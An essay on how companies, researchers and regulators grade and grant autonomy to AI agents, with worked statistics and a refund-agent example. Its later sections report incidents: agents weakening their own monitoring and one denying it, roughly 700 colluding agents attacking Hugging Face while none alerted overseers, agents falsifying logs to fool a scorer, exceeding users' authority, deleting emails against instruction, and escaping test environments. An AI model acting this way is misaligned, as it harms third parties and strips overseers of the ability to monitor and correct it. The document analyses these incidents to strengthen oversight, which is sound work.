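ExxonMobil needed a way to review AI agents across the company. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and four colleagues at ExxonMobil give each agent two grades. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what the agent can do. The allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, describes how much the company lets it do, and should never exceed the accountability the company is prepared to accept.

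At A2 an agent gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but don't watch the steps. At A5 they only set policy. Reviewers first grade the agent's capability, which sets the highest level allowed. They then assess the risk and choose a lower level if it is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

### One agent, several grades

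When asked to "find and fix data gaps", one of ExxonMobil's agents locates a gap in the sensor data from drilling sites, reads the logs to work out the cause, and starts a job to fill in the missing data. A person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The capability and allowed autonomy grades in the table come from Zheng and colleagues. The other grades are estimates based on each scale's definitions.

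| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | C4 | The agent works out the steps from a goal |
| Allowed autonomy level | A3 | A person supervises and approves consequential actions |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues' scale) | 4, approver | The person signs off on the work and doesn't share it |
| AI's role (Morris and colleagues' scale) | 4, expert | The AI leads and the person guides it |
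| Adapted driving levels | 2 | A person has to supervise, as in a level 2 car |

So the same agent could correctly be rated 2, 3 or 4. If ExxonMobil let it only recommend repairs, its allowed level would drop to A2 and the user would become an operator, but its capability level would stay at C4.

The company keeps the agent at A3 because a badly managed repair job could corrupt downstream data. Zheng and colleagues also defend A3 by arguing that repairs are reversible. These claims are consistent only if somebody notices the corruption, which they warn can be silent.

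Another ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company limits it to advice because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

Both systems are in use, so ExxonMobil has tried grading permission separately from capability, but it has not yet reported moving either system to a higher level. Zheng and colleagues say that an agent could move up as "operational confidence grows" and as ways to undo its work improve, but they don't specify a test for either condition.

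### Certificates for how independently an agent behaves

Nearly everyone who writes about autonomy levels for AI agents agrees that an agent should earn its autonomy. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for instance, proposes that progress depend on demonstrated reliability instead of "assumptions of readiness". Writers agree less on how much reliability is enough and who should check it.

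Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The body would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or setting would require renewal, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

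A certificate would show how independently an agent behaves, not whether it is safe. A level 2 agent can give terrible advice about a medicine even though it works closely with its user, and a level 5 agent is harmless if it can only use a calculator. The certificate is useful as one part of a safety case. A hospital could argue that an agent is safe partly because it always consults a doctor first, and use the certificate as evidence that it does so. The hospital would still have to show that the doctor catches the agent's errors.

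Even the narrower claim takes a lot of testing. By the zero-failure formula, testers would need to observe about 3,000 required consultations, with none skipped, to show with 95% confidence that an agent skips fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Certificates could also help people combine agents from different developers. A group of only level 1 agents would do nothing, because each would wait for instructions. A group of level 5 agents might barely communicate, which would make it hard to steer. Feng and colleagues propose the certificates but report no trial of them.

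### Finding the least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. Testers set a pass mark and first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fails, they repeat the test with a person, or another AI, who can give approvals. They then add advice, then shared work, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

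Suppose an agent completes 72 of 100 tasks alone, 84 with approvals, and 93 when it can also ask for advice.

| Pass mark | Least help that reaches it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 5 |
| 80% | Approvals | 4 |
| 90% | Approvals and advice | 3 |

The choice of pass mark moves the agent by two levels. Chance can also affect the grade, since 93 successes in 100 tasks are consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%, which is below the 90% mark. A more skilled helper might also raise the scores, and the grade would then partly reflect the helper's skill.

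The method also fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' own view that autonomy is a design choice. An agent that acts without asking anyone but does the work badly would get a low grade because it needs a lot of help, even though it doesn't wait for that help before acting. The grade is therefore better evidence of how much support an agent needs than of how it will behave without support.

Assisted evaluation fixes a weakness in tests for dangerous abilities. Some companies' safety frameworks include tests of whether an agent can complete a risky task, such as earning its own money, entirely alone. An agent that fails alone but succeeds once somebody clicks "approve" would look safe on such a test, though in practice it is about as risky as one that needs no approval. An assisted test would reveal that risk. Like the certificates, assisted evaluation is still a proposal.

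### Promotion by how often people correct the agent

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that a company promote an agent one skill at a time. For example, an agent might send routine replies by itself while a person still approves its price quotes. For each skill, the agent first only observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone.

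After the observation stage, every promotion has to meet these conditions:

- People corrected a smaller share of the agent's latest batch of work than they did three batches earlier.
- That share is below a fixed limit.
- If the company has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the batch scored well.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

The skill drops back without a human decision if people correct too much of the work or if requests become too unlike the ones the agent knows. This asymmetry is sensible because a late demotion can hurt somebody, while a needless one wastes some time.

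The test for improvement is less convincing. An agent that needed no corrections from the start could never pass it, because it can't do better than zero. An agent that isn't improving can also pass by luck. If people correct 2% of its work throughout, the latest batch of 100 will need fewer corrections than the earlier one about 40% of the time.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to check. After the last promotion, people step in only for exceptions and correct less because they see less. This weakens the signal that should trigger a demotion at the stage when the agent is acting alone.

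Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each test and had another AI model grade the answers. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and switching to a different technique restored it. This is some evidence that software can notice and repair a drop in quality. The pilot did not test promotion or demotion, so it does not show whether the promotion rules pick the right moment.

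### Evidence gates for coding agents

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) start by asking whether anything has confirmed a coding agent's report that it has finished. They work at Intel and examined 45 real coding sessions from April to October 2026. Their prototype reads an agent's logs and separates the agent's claims from the evidence for them.

An estimated 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and for 186 of those (58%), the work was not checked between the edit and the mark.

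Khan and Kumar propose these levels, each with its own evidence requirements, or gate.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | None |
| 1 | Edit files with a person's involvement | A record of which edits succeeded; the user learns how often work comes back unchecked |
| 2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Each claim of completion has proof or a warning; no passwords in stored logs |
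| 3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A trace of every file version that passes between agents; proof for at least 95% of completion claims |
| 4 | Merge and release code within a policy | A signed record of each file's origin; tests that confirm the finished task; automatic loss of permission if results get worse |

The sessions studied fell well short of the 95% target for level 3. Proof existed for 136 of the 322 completed items (42%), and meeting the target would have taken 306.

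Even the figure of 136 may make the agents look better than they are, because the prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed. A failed test therefore counts as proof, and so does simply running the edited program. Khan and Kumar put recording the result first on their list of improvements, and say that the gates from level 2 upwards need it. On the other hand, they couldn't see any testing that the developer did by hand outside the agent, so some "unchecked" work had probably been checked.

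The sessions came from one developer using one product, so the percentages are a poor guide to other teams. They do show that the problem occurs in ordinary work while a person is waiting to receive the result, and at level 4 no person would be waiting.

An agent would hold its autonomy level for one class of task and lose it automatically when a measure got worse, for example after a model upgrade that left more work unchecked. The trigger needs to allow for chance variation. Suppose an agent normally leaves 6% of its work unchecked, and the rule demotes it if more than 5 of its last 50 jobs were unchecked. Chance alone would trigger the rule about 8% of the time, causing roughly four needless demotions a year if the rule were applied to a new set of 50 jobs each week. Khan and Kumar have measured the evidence, but the software that would enforce the gates doesn't exist yet.

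Satellite mapping is another example of how far agents are from passing such gates. After a flood or an earthquake, analysts use satellite images to map the damage for rescuers. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) adapts the five user roles to this work and sets the evidence required for each. One gate requires the agent to succeed every time it repeats a task and to report when it has no suitable image. Repetition is a tough test because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, if its attempts are independent. A later gate replays past disasters and compares the agent's maps with those that analysts delivered at the time.

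No agent has formally passed even that first gate, partly because no benchmark reports both measures. *Trust Before Autonomy* concludes that current evidence supports only the operator and collaborator roles. It would allow full autonomy only for minor subtasks, such as screening out cloudy images.

### Permission that shrinks when its evidence no longer applies

A demotion rule based on errors reacts after something has gone wrong. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reducing an agent's permission as soon as the evidence behind it stops applying. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it passes two tests:

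*e* counts = *e* is still valid at *t* AND *e* applies to current conditions

A test report can be valid but not apply to the conditions an agent now faces. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone, and then the market crashes. The agent hasn't changed and the old results are still genuine, but they are weak evidence of how it will trade in a crash. The system would cut the agent's trading limit, require a person's approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. It could restore the agent's permissions when the old conditions return or new tests cover the crash, though never beyond a ceiling that a person has set.

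An agent that rewrites its own instructions or learns new skills would get the same treatment. It would not keep its permission just because its name and password are unchanged.

An agent's permission might also shrink while an approved order waits in a queue. Shajari gives each state of permission a version number. If the agent got approval under version 41 and the current version is 42, a checkpoint rejects the order and the agent has to apply again.

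The approach depends on someone listing in advance the conditions the tests assumed, such as calm markets, and on a monitor detecting when one no longer holds. If an unlisted condition fails, the agent keeps its full permission. Shajari tested a prototype that reduced and restored permission, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected out-of-date orders. The tests used a simulated broker, with no real money or market, and covered only trading.

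### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's official guidance is the most detailed of the three considered here. Its digital ministry, MDDI, launched a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes as the first of its kind. The country's infocomm regulator, IMDA, published an expanded version in May.

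IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues but omits their consultant level, leaving four levels of human involvement in which the human operates, collaborates, approves or observes. Adjacent levels can differ only slightly. For example, an agent that needs approval before making any payment belongs at the collaborative level, while one that needs it only for payments above a set amount belongs at the next level up.

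The framework asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If the approval system fails or the supervisor can't be reached, the default should be to refuse the action. Organisations should also audit supervisors by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but doesn't specify what rate is too low.

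IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout, beginning with trained users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has tried this with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave two agents to its own employees only, kept them off critical systems, and barred them from connecting to outside tools. During this phase, it also built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. The second phase, which was starting when IMDA published its update, extends the agents to other agencies and later to contractors. IMDA's account describes the new safeguards and the practical problems GovTech fixed, but it doesn't give a failure rate that the agents had to meet before the expansion.

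Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | The agent's permission |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the employee who made the request confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Fixing connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
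| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | None |

This is a real deployment, and it divides the work sensibly. But Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, and an employee may have read a folder before losing access to it. The person who confirms the action is also the one who asked for the access.

NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage on agents. Its general AI risk framework covers how organisations govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but doesn't set autonomy levels. According to Shajari, a 2026 NIST concept paper identifies agents' changing identity and permissions as an emerging problem for standards. Identifying this problem is a step towards knowing which agent did what and on whose authority, which a company would need to know before it could keep a track record for any agent.

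Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The overseers must be able to understand the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The safeguards must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. Khan and Kumar suggest that a display separating proven claims from unproven ones would help, though they offer this as a rough guide, not legal advice.

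Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it allows considerable autonomy. But it would be hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' level 5, where an observer can only read a log and shut everything down. The observer could not overrule one bad rejection while letting the agent continue with the other applicants.

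## Whether these criteria hold for general-purpose AI agents

Most proposals for grading AI agents borrow their method from cars, drones and medical devices. A company sets operating limits, collects a track record inside them, and lets the agent do more if the record is good. For this to work, five premises have to be true:

- The task has limits, and the agent stays within them.
- Somebody notices the agent's failures and counts them.
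- One failure doesn't make others more likely.
- The agent behaves in use much as it did in tests.
- Somebody knows how often people get the same work wrong, so there is a standard to compare the agent with.

Narrow machines satisfy these premises only roughly. Waymo's record combines results from many versions of its software, and IDx-DR missed far more sick patients in clinics than its laboratory results had suggested. But people could measure those gaps and allow for them. In 2026, an agent with one well-defined job can satisfy the premises about as well as a robotaxi does, while an agent with free use of a computer falls well short on all five.

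### What agents have in their favour

Agents are in some ways much easier to test than cars. A company can connect an agent to a copy of its order database, where no customer will see the agent's mistakes. It can also run many copies at once. If an agent takes two minutes per request, 100 copies can work through 30,000 old requests in ten hours, whereas RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars needed 12.5 years for its test. If there are no errors and the requests are varied enough, 30,000 requests are enough to support a limit of 1 error in 10,000 by the zero-failure formula.

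Testers can also plant faults and count how many an agent misses. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which Ghanem cites as evidence that some systems can work unsupervised. The organisers hid 63 flaws in real programs and banned human help. The finalists' systems missed nine of the flaws and found the other 54. They produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

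Another advantage is that a company can replay last month's logged requests to a new version of an agent and compare its decisions with the old ones. This works well when each decision depends on a single request, but less well for long exchanges, because the customer's later messages in the log respond to the old version's replies.

There is also some evidence from real use. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's own staff gave it doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A company would hope to see this pattern before giving an agent more autonomy, but part of the improvement may have come from staff learning which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them.

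Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, make the general case for applying these criteria to AI agents. They surveyed agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks, and concluded that all four fields face the same problem under different names. They want graded certification like that in aviation and car safety, including operating limits and a way for agents to detect when they have exceeded them. However, they also found that none of the fields has standard tests of trustworthiness, adequate human oversight or safety guarantees for when conditions change. Their survey is a good argument for building such a certification scheme, but most of its parts don't exist yet.

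### Whether the task has limits

OpenAI's agents did much better on some parts of AI research than on others. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that, without human help, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models.

Suppose OpenAI gave an agent permission to do both. If monitoring were four-fifths of its work, it would succeed at 68% of its tasks. If monitoring were only one-fifth, the same agent would succeed at 36%. A single success rate for a general-purpose agent therefore depends heavily on which tasks people gave it during the measurement.

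The same problem affects trends. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents. A company can avoid much of this confusion by keeping records and granting permission separately for each type of task.

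It also has to keep the agent inside that type of task. A drone operator draws the boundary on a map, but an agent's boundary is often just a sentence in its instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. Her inbox was very large, and the instruction apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

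SmarterArticles also reports that in thousands of tests run by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. Tests like these usually create opportunities to overstep, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But even a tenth of the test rate would be far too high for an agent that can spend money.

A limit is much stronger if other software enforces it. If Yue's agent had used an account that couldn't delete anything, losing the instruction would have done no harm. But enforced limits can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on fetching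 web pages. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, though some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

European drone rules deal with escaped drones by requiring the operator to consider everyone within three minutes' flight. An AI agent connected to the internet has no comparable area, because it can reach a server in another country about as easily as one in the next room.

### Whether anyone notices the failures

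When an AI agent does something wrong on a computer, the only trace may be a line in a log, whereas a robotaxi that hits a cyclist leaves damage, an injured person and usually a police report.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. But the government's count of such breaches would have been one too low for about three months, and a backup kept for 30 days would have expired before anyone knew to use it.

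Agents can also affect the systems that monitor them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026) adds that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission, and that one of them then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Weaker monitoring produces fewer alarms, so an agent's track record would look better even as the agent became less reliable.

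The largest incident of the year happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI gave the three investigators access to its records. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

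According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI to what the others were doing, and none did. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked. The falsification was small in scale and seemed to be aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. But the usual statistics for judging a track record assume that the machine under test isn't editing its logs.

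Reading the logs is also difficult. The investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Incident counts are growing, but they are hard to turn into rates. METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents at four large AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they did. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns at least 80 escapes from test environments. Neither count includes how much the agents ran, the same gap as in crash reports without mileage.

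Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to fill part of this gap. AI companies would publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions, and outside evaluators working inside Anthropic would report incidents. This would mostly cover agents inside AI companies. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests from its customers' agents belong to the same task, or whether anyone checks the results, so customers would have to keep that record themselves.

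### Whether failures are independent

During the attack on Hugging Face, 533 agents were active on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined partly because others were already doing it, so their failures were not independent.

There is a standard way to estimate how much such a group can teach a tester. If *n* agents' results are correlated, they contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

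*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two agents' results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always fail together. The last column is a rough guide that applies the zero-failure formula to a test with no failures.

| Correlation between agents | What 1,200 agents are worth | Failure rate that a clean test rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 independent agents | Above 0.25% |
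| 0.01 | 92 | Above 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | Above 30% |

Even a correlation between agents' results that is too small to notice in a test with a few agents would remove most of the evidence that a large test would otherwise provide. Running more copies therefore adds little evidence, which weakens one of the main arguments for testing agents at scale.

The attack is an extreme case. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents shared a message board, which most office agents don't have. Wijk and colleagues also describe one agent that declined to take part. Customer-service agents shouldn't be expected to attack another company at the same rate (700 of every 1,200). Robotaxis can also fail together, for example after a bad software update. But one robotaxi that drives into a construction zone doesn't persuade the others to follow it, so a regulator can learn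 about a fleet by watching its cars one at a time. Testing the agents in OpenAI's exercise one at a time would have missed what they did as a group.

Correlation also matters when one AI model checks another. Suppose a tenth of a company's requests are hard. An agent gets 11% of the hard requests and 1% of the easy ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 2%. The model that checks its work misses 55% of the errors on hard requests and 5% of those on easy ones. If it were tested on errors planted in the usual mix of requests, it would miss 10%. Multiplying 2% by 10% gives an estimate of 20 undetected errors in 10,000 requests. The actual number is 65, because both models have trouble with the same requests.

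Ghanem proposes measuring this directly by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's own errors and errors planted from elsewhere. He cites research suggesting that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and two 2026 experiments in which coding agents' programs often failed for the same reasons. People share blind spots as well, so adding a person isn't the only remedy. A fixed rule in ordinary software can be better. For example, a payment system that never refunds more than the customer paid will block a larger refund however convincing the agent's explanation is.

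### Whether tests predict use

The best models can give a correct answer and then get the same question wrong on the next try. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

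The drop is what five independent tries at 97% would produce, but it changes what a passed test means. If an AED's software classifies a recorded heart rhythm correctly, it should do so again when given the same recording, whereas an agent that handles an angry customer well one day might not do so the next. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so 14% is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary work. Still, a company should follow the satellite-mapping proposal and count a test case as passed only if every repeat succeeds, with the wording varied each time. Companies can afford this because testing copies of an agent costs little.

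Some differences between tests and real use are harder to anticipate. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox before she gave it her real one. The important difference seems to have been the number of emails, which few people would think to list as an operating limit. Al-Refai and colleagues found the same mismatch between benchmarks and operating needs in all four fields they surveyed.

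Unlike an insulin pump, an agent may also work out how a test is scored. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did extensive research on the scorer, and at least 20% of those in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Such an agent might pass a test without having the ability or restraint that the test was supposed to measure. But OpenAI learned all this from a test, so tests can still reveal that an agent is unfit for a job.

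### Whether there is a human standard

Regulators can compare a robotaxi with human drivers because police have counted crashes for decades. There is no similar record of how often an analyst chooses a misleading measure or a manager sends an unwise email.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives a strong reason not to score an agent instead by how often a company's staff agree with it. Fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which was randomly assigned an option to favour. The analysts went along with it 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, the figure should have been about 50%. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because these judgement calls had more than one reasonable answer. But a company that measured agreement would have recorded about 86% whichever option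 the agent recommended.

The 91% agreement rate among Utah's doctors may have the same flaw. As with the radiologist and her scans, a fair comparison requires people to decide some cases before seeing the machine's answer.

Even then, an equal error rate doesn't make an agent equivalent to an employee. Shajari points out that companies trust staff with authority partly because they are also restrained by things such as professional duties, colleagues, the law and the risk of losing their job. An employee may be able and allowed to do something and still refrain because it looks wrong. These restraints are far from perfect, since people do steal from their employers. But if 1,200 employees had discovered that hundreds of their colleagues were breaking into another company, it's hard to believe that none of them would have told a manager.

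### A refund agent that starts paying

For example, an online shop might receive 1,000 refund requests a day. An agent reads each request and the order record, and drafts a decision. A clerk spends about a minute checking each draft, which costs the shop 50 cents. The shop wants the agent to pay some refunds by itself.

The shop starts by letting the agent pay but never refuse. A wrong payment costs the shop money, while a wrong refusal costs the customer, who may not bother to complain. Refusals, large refunds and unusual cases therefore still go to a clerk. That leaves about 700 refunds a day, averaging $35, for the agent to pay alone, on these terms:

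| Term | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | $100 per refund and $30,000 a day, only to the card that paid for the order | The payment system enforces it, so it holds even if the agent ignores its instructions |
| Error bound | Fewer than 1% of payments wrong | By the break-even rule, acting alone stops paying at an added error rate of 1.4% |
| Undo period | 48 hours before any money leaves | A clerk can cancel a payment, but getting money back from a customer is slow and often fails |
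| Audit rate | A random 10%, about 70 payments a day, checked the same day | Checks have to finish within the undo period |
| Step-down trigger | Eight wrong payments in any seven days of audits | Every payment then needs a clerk's approval again |

Before the step up, the shop replays old requests in a copy of its system to remove the obvious faults. Then, over a month that includes a sale, clerks decide 3,000 suitable requests without seeing the agent's drafts, and a senior clerk settles any differences. The agent passes if no more than 20 of the payments it proposed were wrong. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 3.5% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 0.5% has a 92% chance.

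After the step up, the audits take over. In a week they cover about 490 payments.

| True share of wrong payments | Chance that a week of audits triggers the step down |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 98% |

The trigger rarely goes off when the agent is working well, and it usually detects a serious decline within a week. A rise in the error rate to 2% would cost up to about $3,400 in that week, which the shop can afford. A faulty update that made 20% of payments wrong would produce about 14 errors in the first day's audit and almost certainly trigger the step down before any of that day's payments went out.

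Stepping down would add 700 checks a day, or nearly 12 hours of work, so the shop needs to have two more people available. Its clerks should still be good at the job, because they have been handling 300 difficult cases a day.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. If one customer finds wording that gets a refund out of the agent, others will copy it, and the 3,000 test cases will contain no example of it. The shop can't rule this out with a larger test, so it has to rely on the daily cap and the 48-hour delay to keep the loss small.

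Suppose the shop then gives the agent a web browser and a staff login so it can resolve complicated cases by itself. The test results are still good evidence of how well it judges refunds, but they are no evidence of what else it might do with the login.

| Premise | Refund agent | Agent with open-ended computer access |
|---|---|---|
| The task has limits | Yes, and the payment system enforces them | No; it can try anything that its login and the internet allow |
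| People notice failures | Mostly; auditors compare payments with order records | Only if they leave traces outside the agent's own log |
| Failures are independent | No; the cap and the delay limit the damage | No; agents may also influence each other, and no single cap covers every kind of harm |
| Tests predict use | Mostly, until customers change their behaviour | Weakly; nobody can list the situations it will meet |
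| There is a human standard | Yes, from the clerks' separate decisions | For only a few of its tasks |

The shop could reasonably keep the browser and let the agent use it only to prepare drafts. This still needs some care, because the agent can leak data just by reading a web page.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would stop well before that point. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that risks to people rise as users give up more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without human constraints. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the mistake by comparing the alert with other warning systems. If no one had been able to question the alert, it could have started a war. They wrote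 the paper while working at Hugging Face, more than a year before the attack on the company.

Ghanem would instead permit autonomy task by task, based on five criteria: the consequences of an error, whether someone can reverse it, how fast the system has to respond, whether anything can verify the result, and whether attackers can interfere. He sees no need for a person to check work that a different kind of software can check independently. He keeps three jobs for people: specifying what the system should do, being accountable for it, and stopping it as a last resort.

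The two positions are close on the refund agent. It can't write its own code or leave the payment system, so it isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, and it does fairly well on Ghanem's criteria. The positions differ on agents with open-ended access. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building a fully autonomous agent, while somebody who approves autonomy by task could in principle approve one task after another until people had little left to do.

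That gradual route has a gap, because approving every assigned task in advance wouldn't have covered the harm to Hugging Face. The harm came from an agent doing something nobody had assigned, not from it doing its assigned task badly. For agents with open-ended access, the evidence from 2026 therefore favours Mitchell and colleagues' position, at least until someone can show that such an agent stays within its limits.

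Their position also has a weakness, because it relies on people keeping meaningful control. In Anthropic's sample of actions by its customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an agent has the most room to go wrong. A rule against full autonomy would also permit an agent whose only restraint was a stop button, even if nobody was watching the agent, and that could be nearly as dangerous as full autonomy.

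Both sides want somebody to be able to stop an agent, but it isn't clear that anyone stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why they ended.
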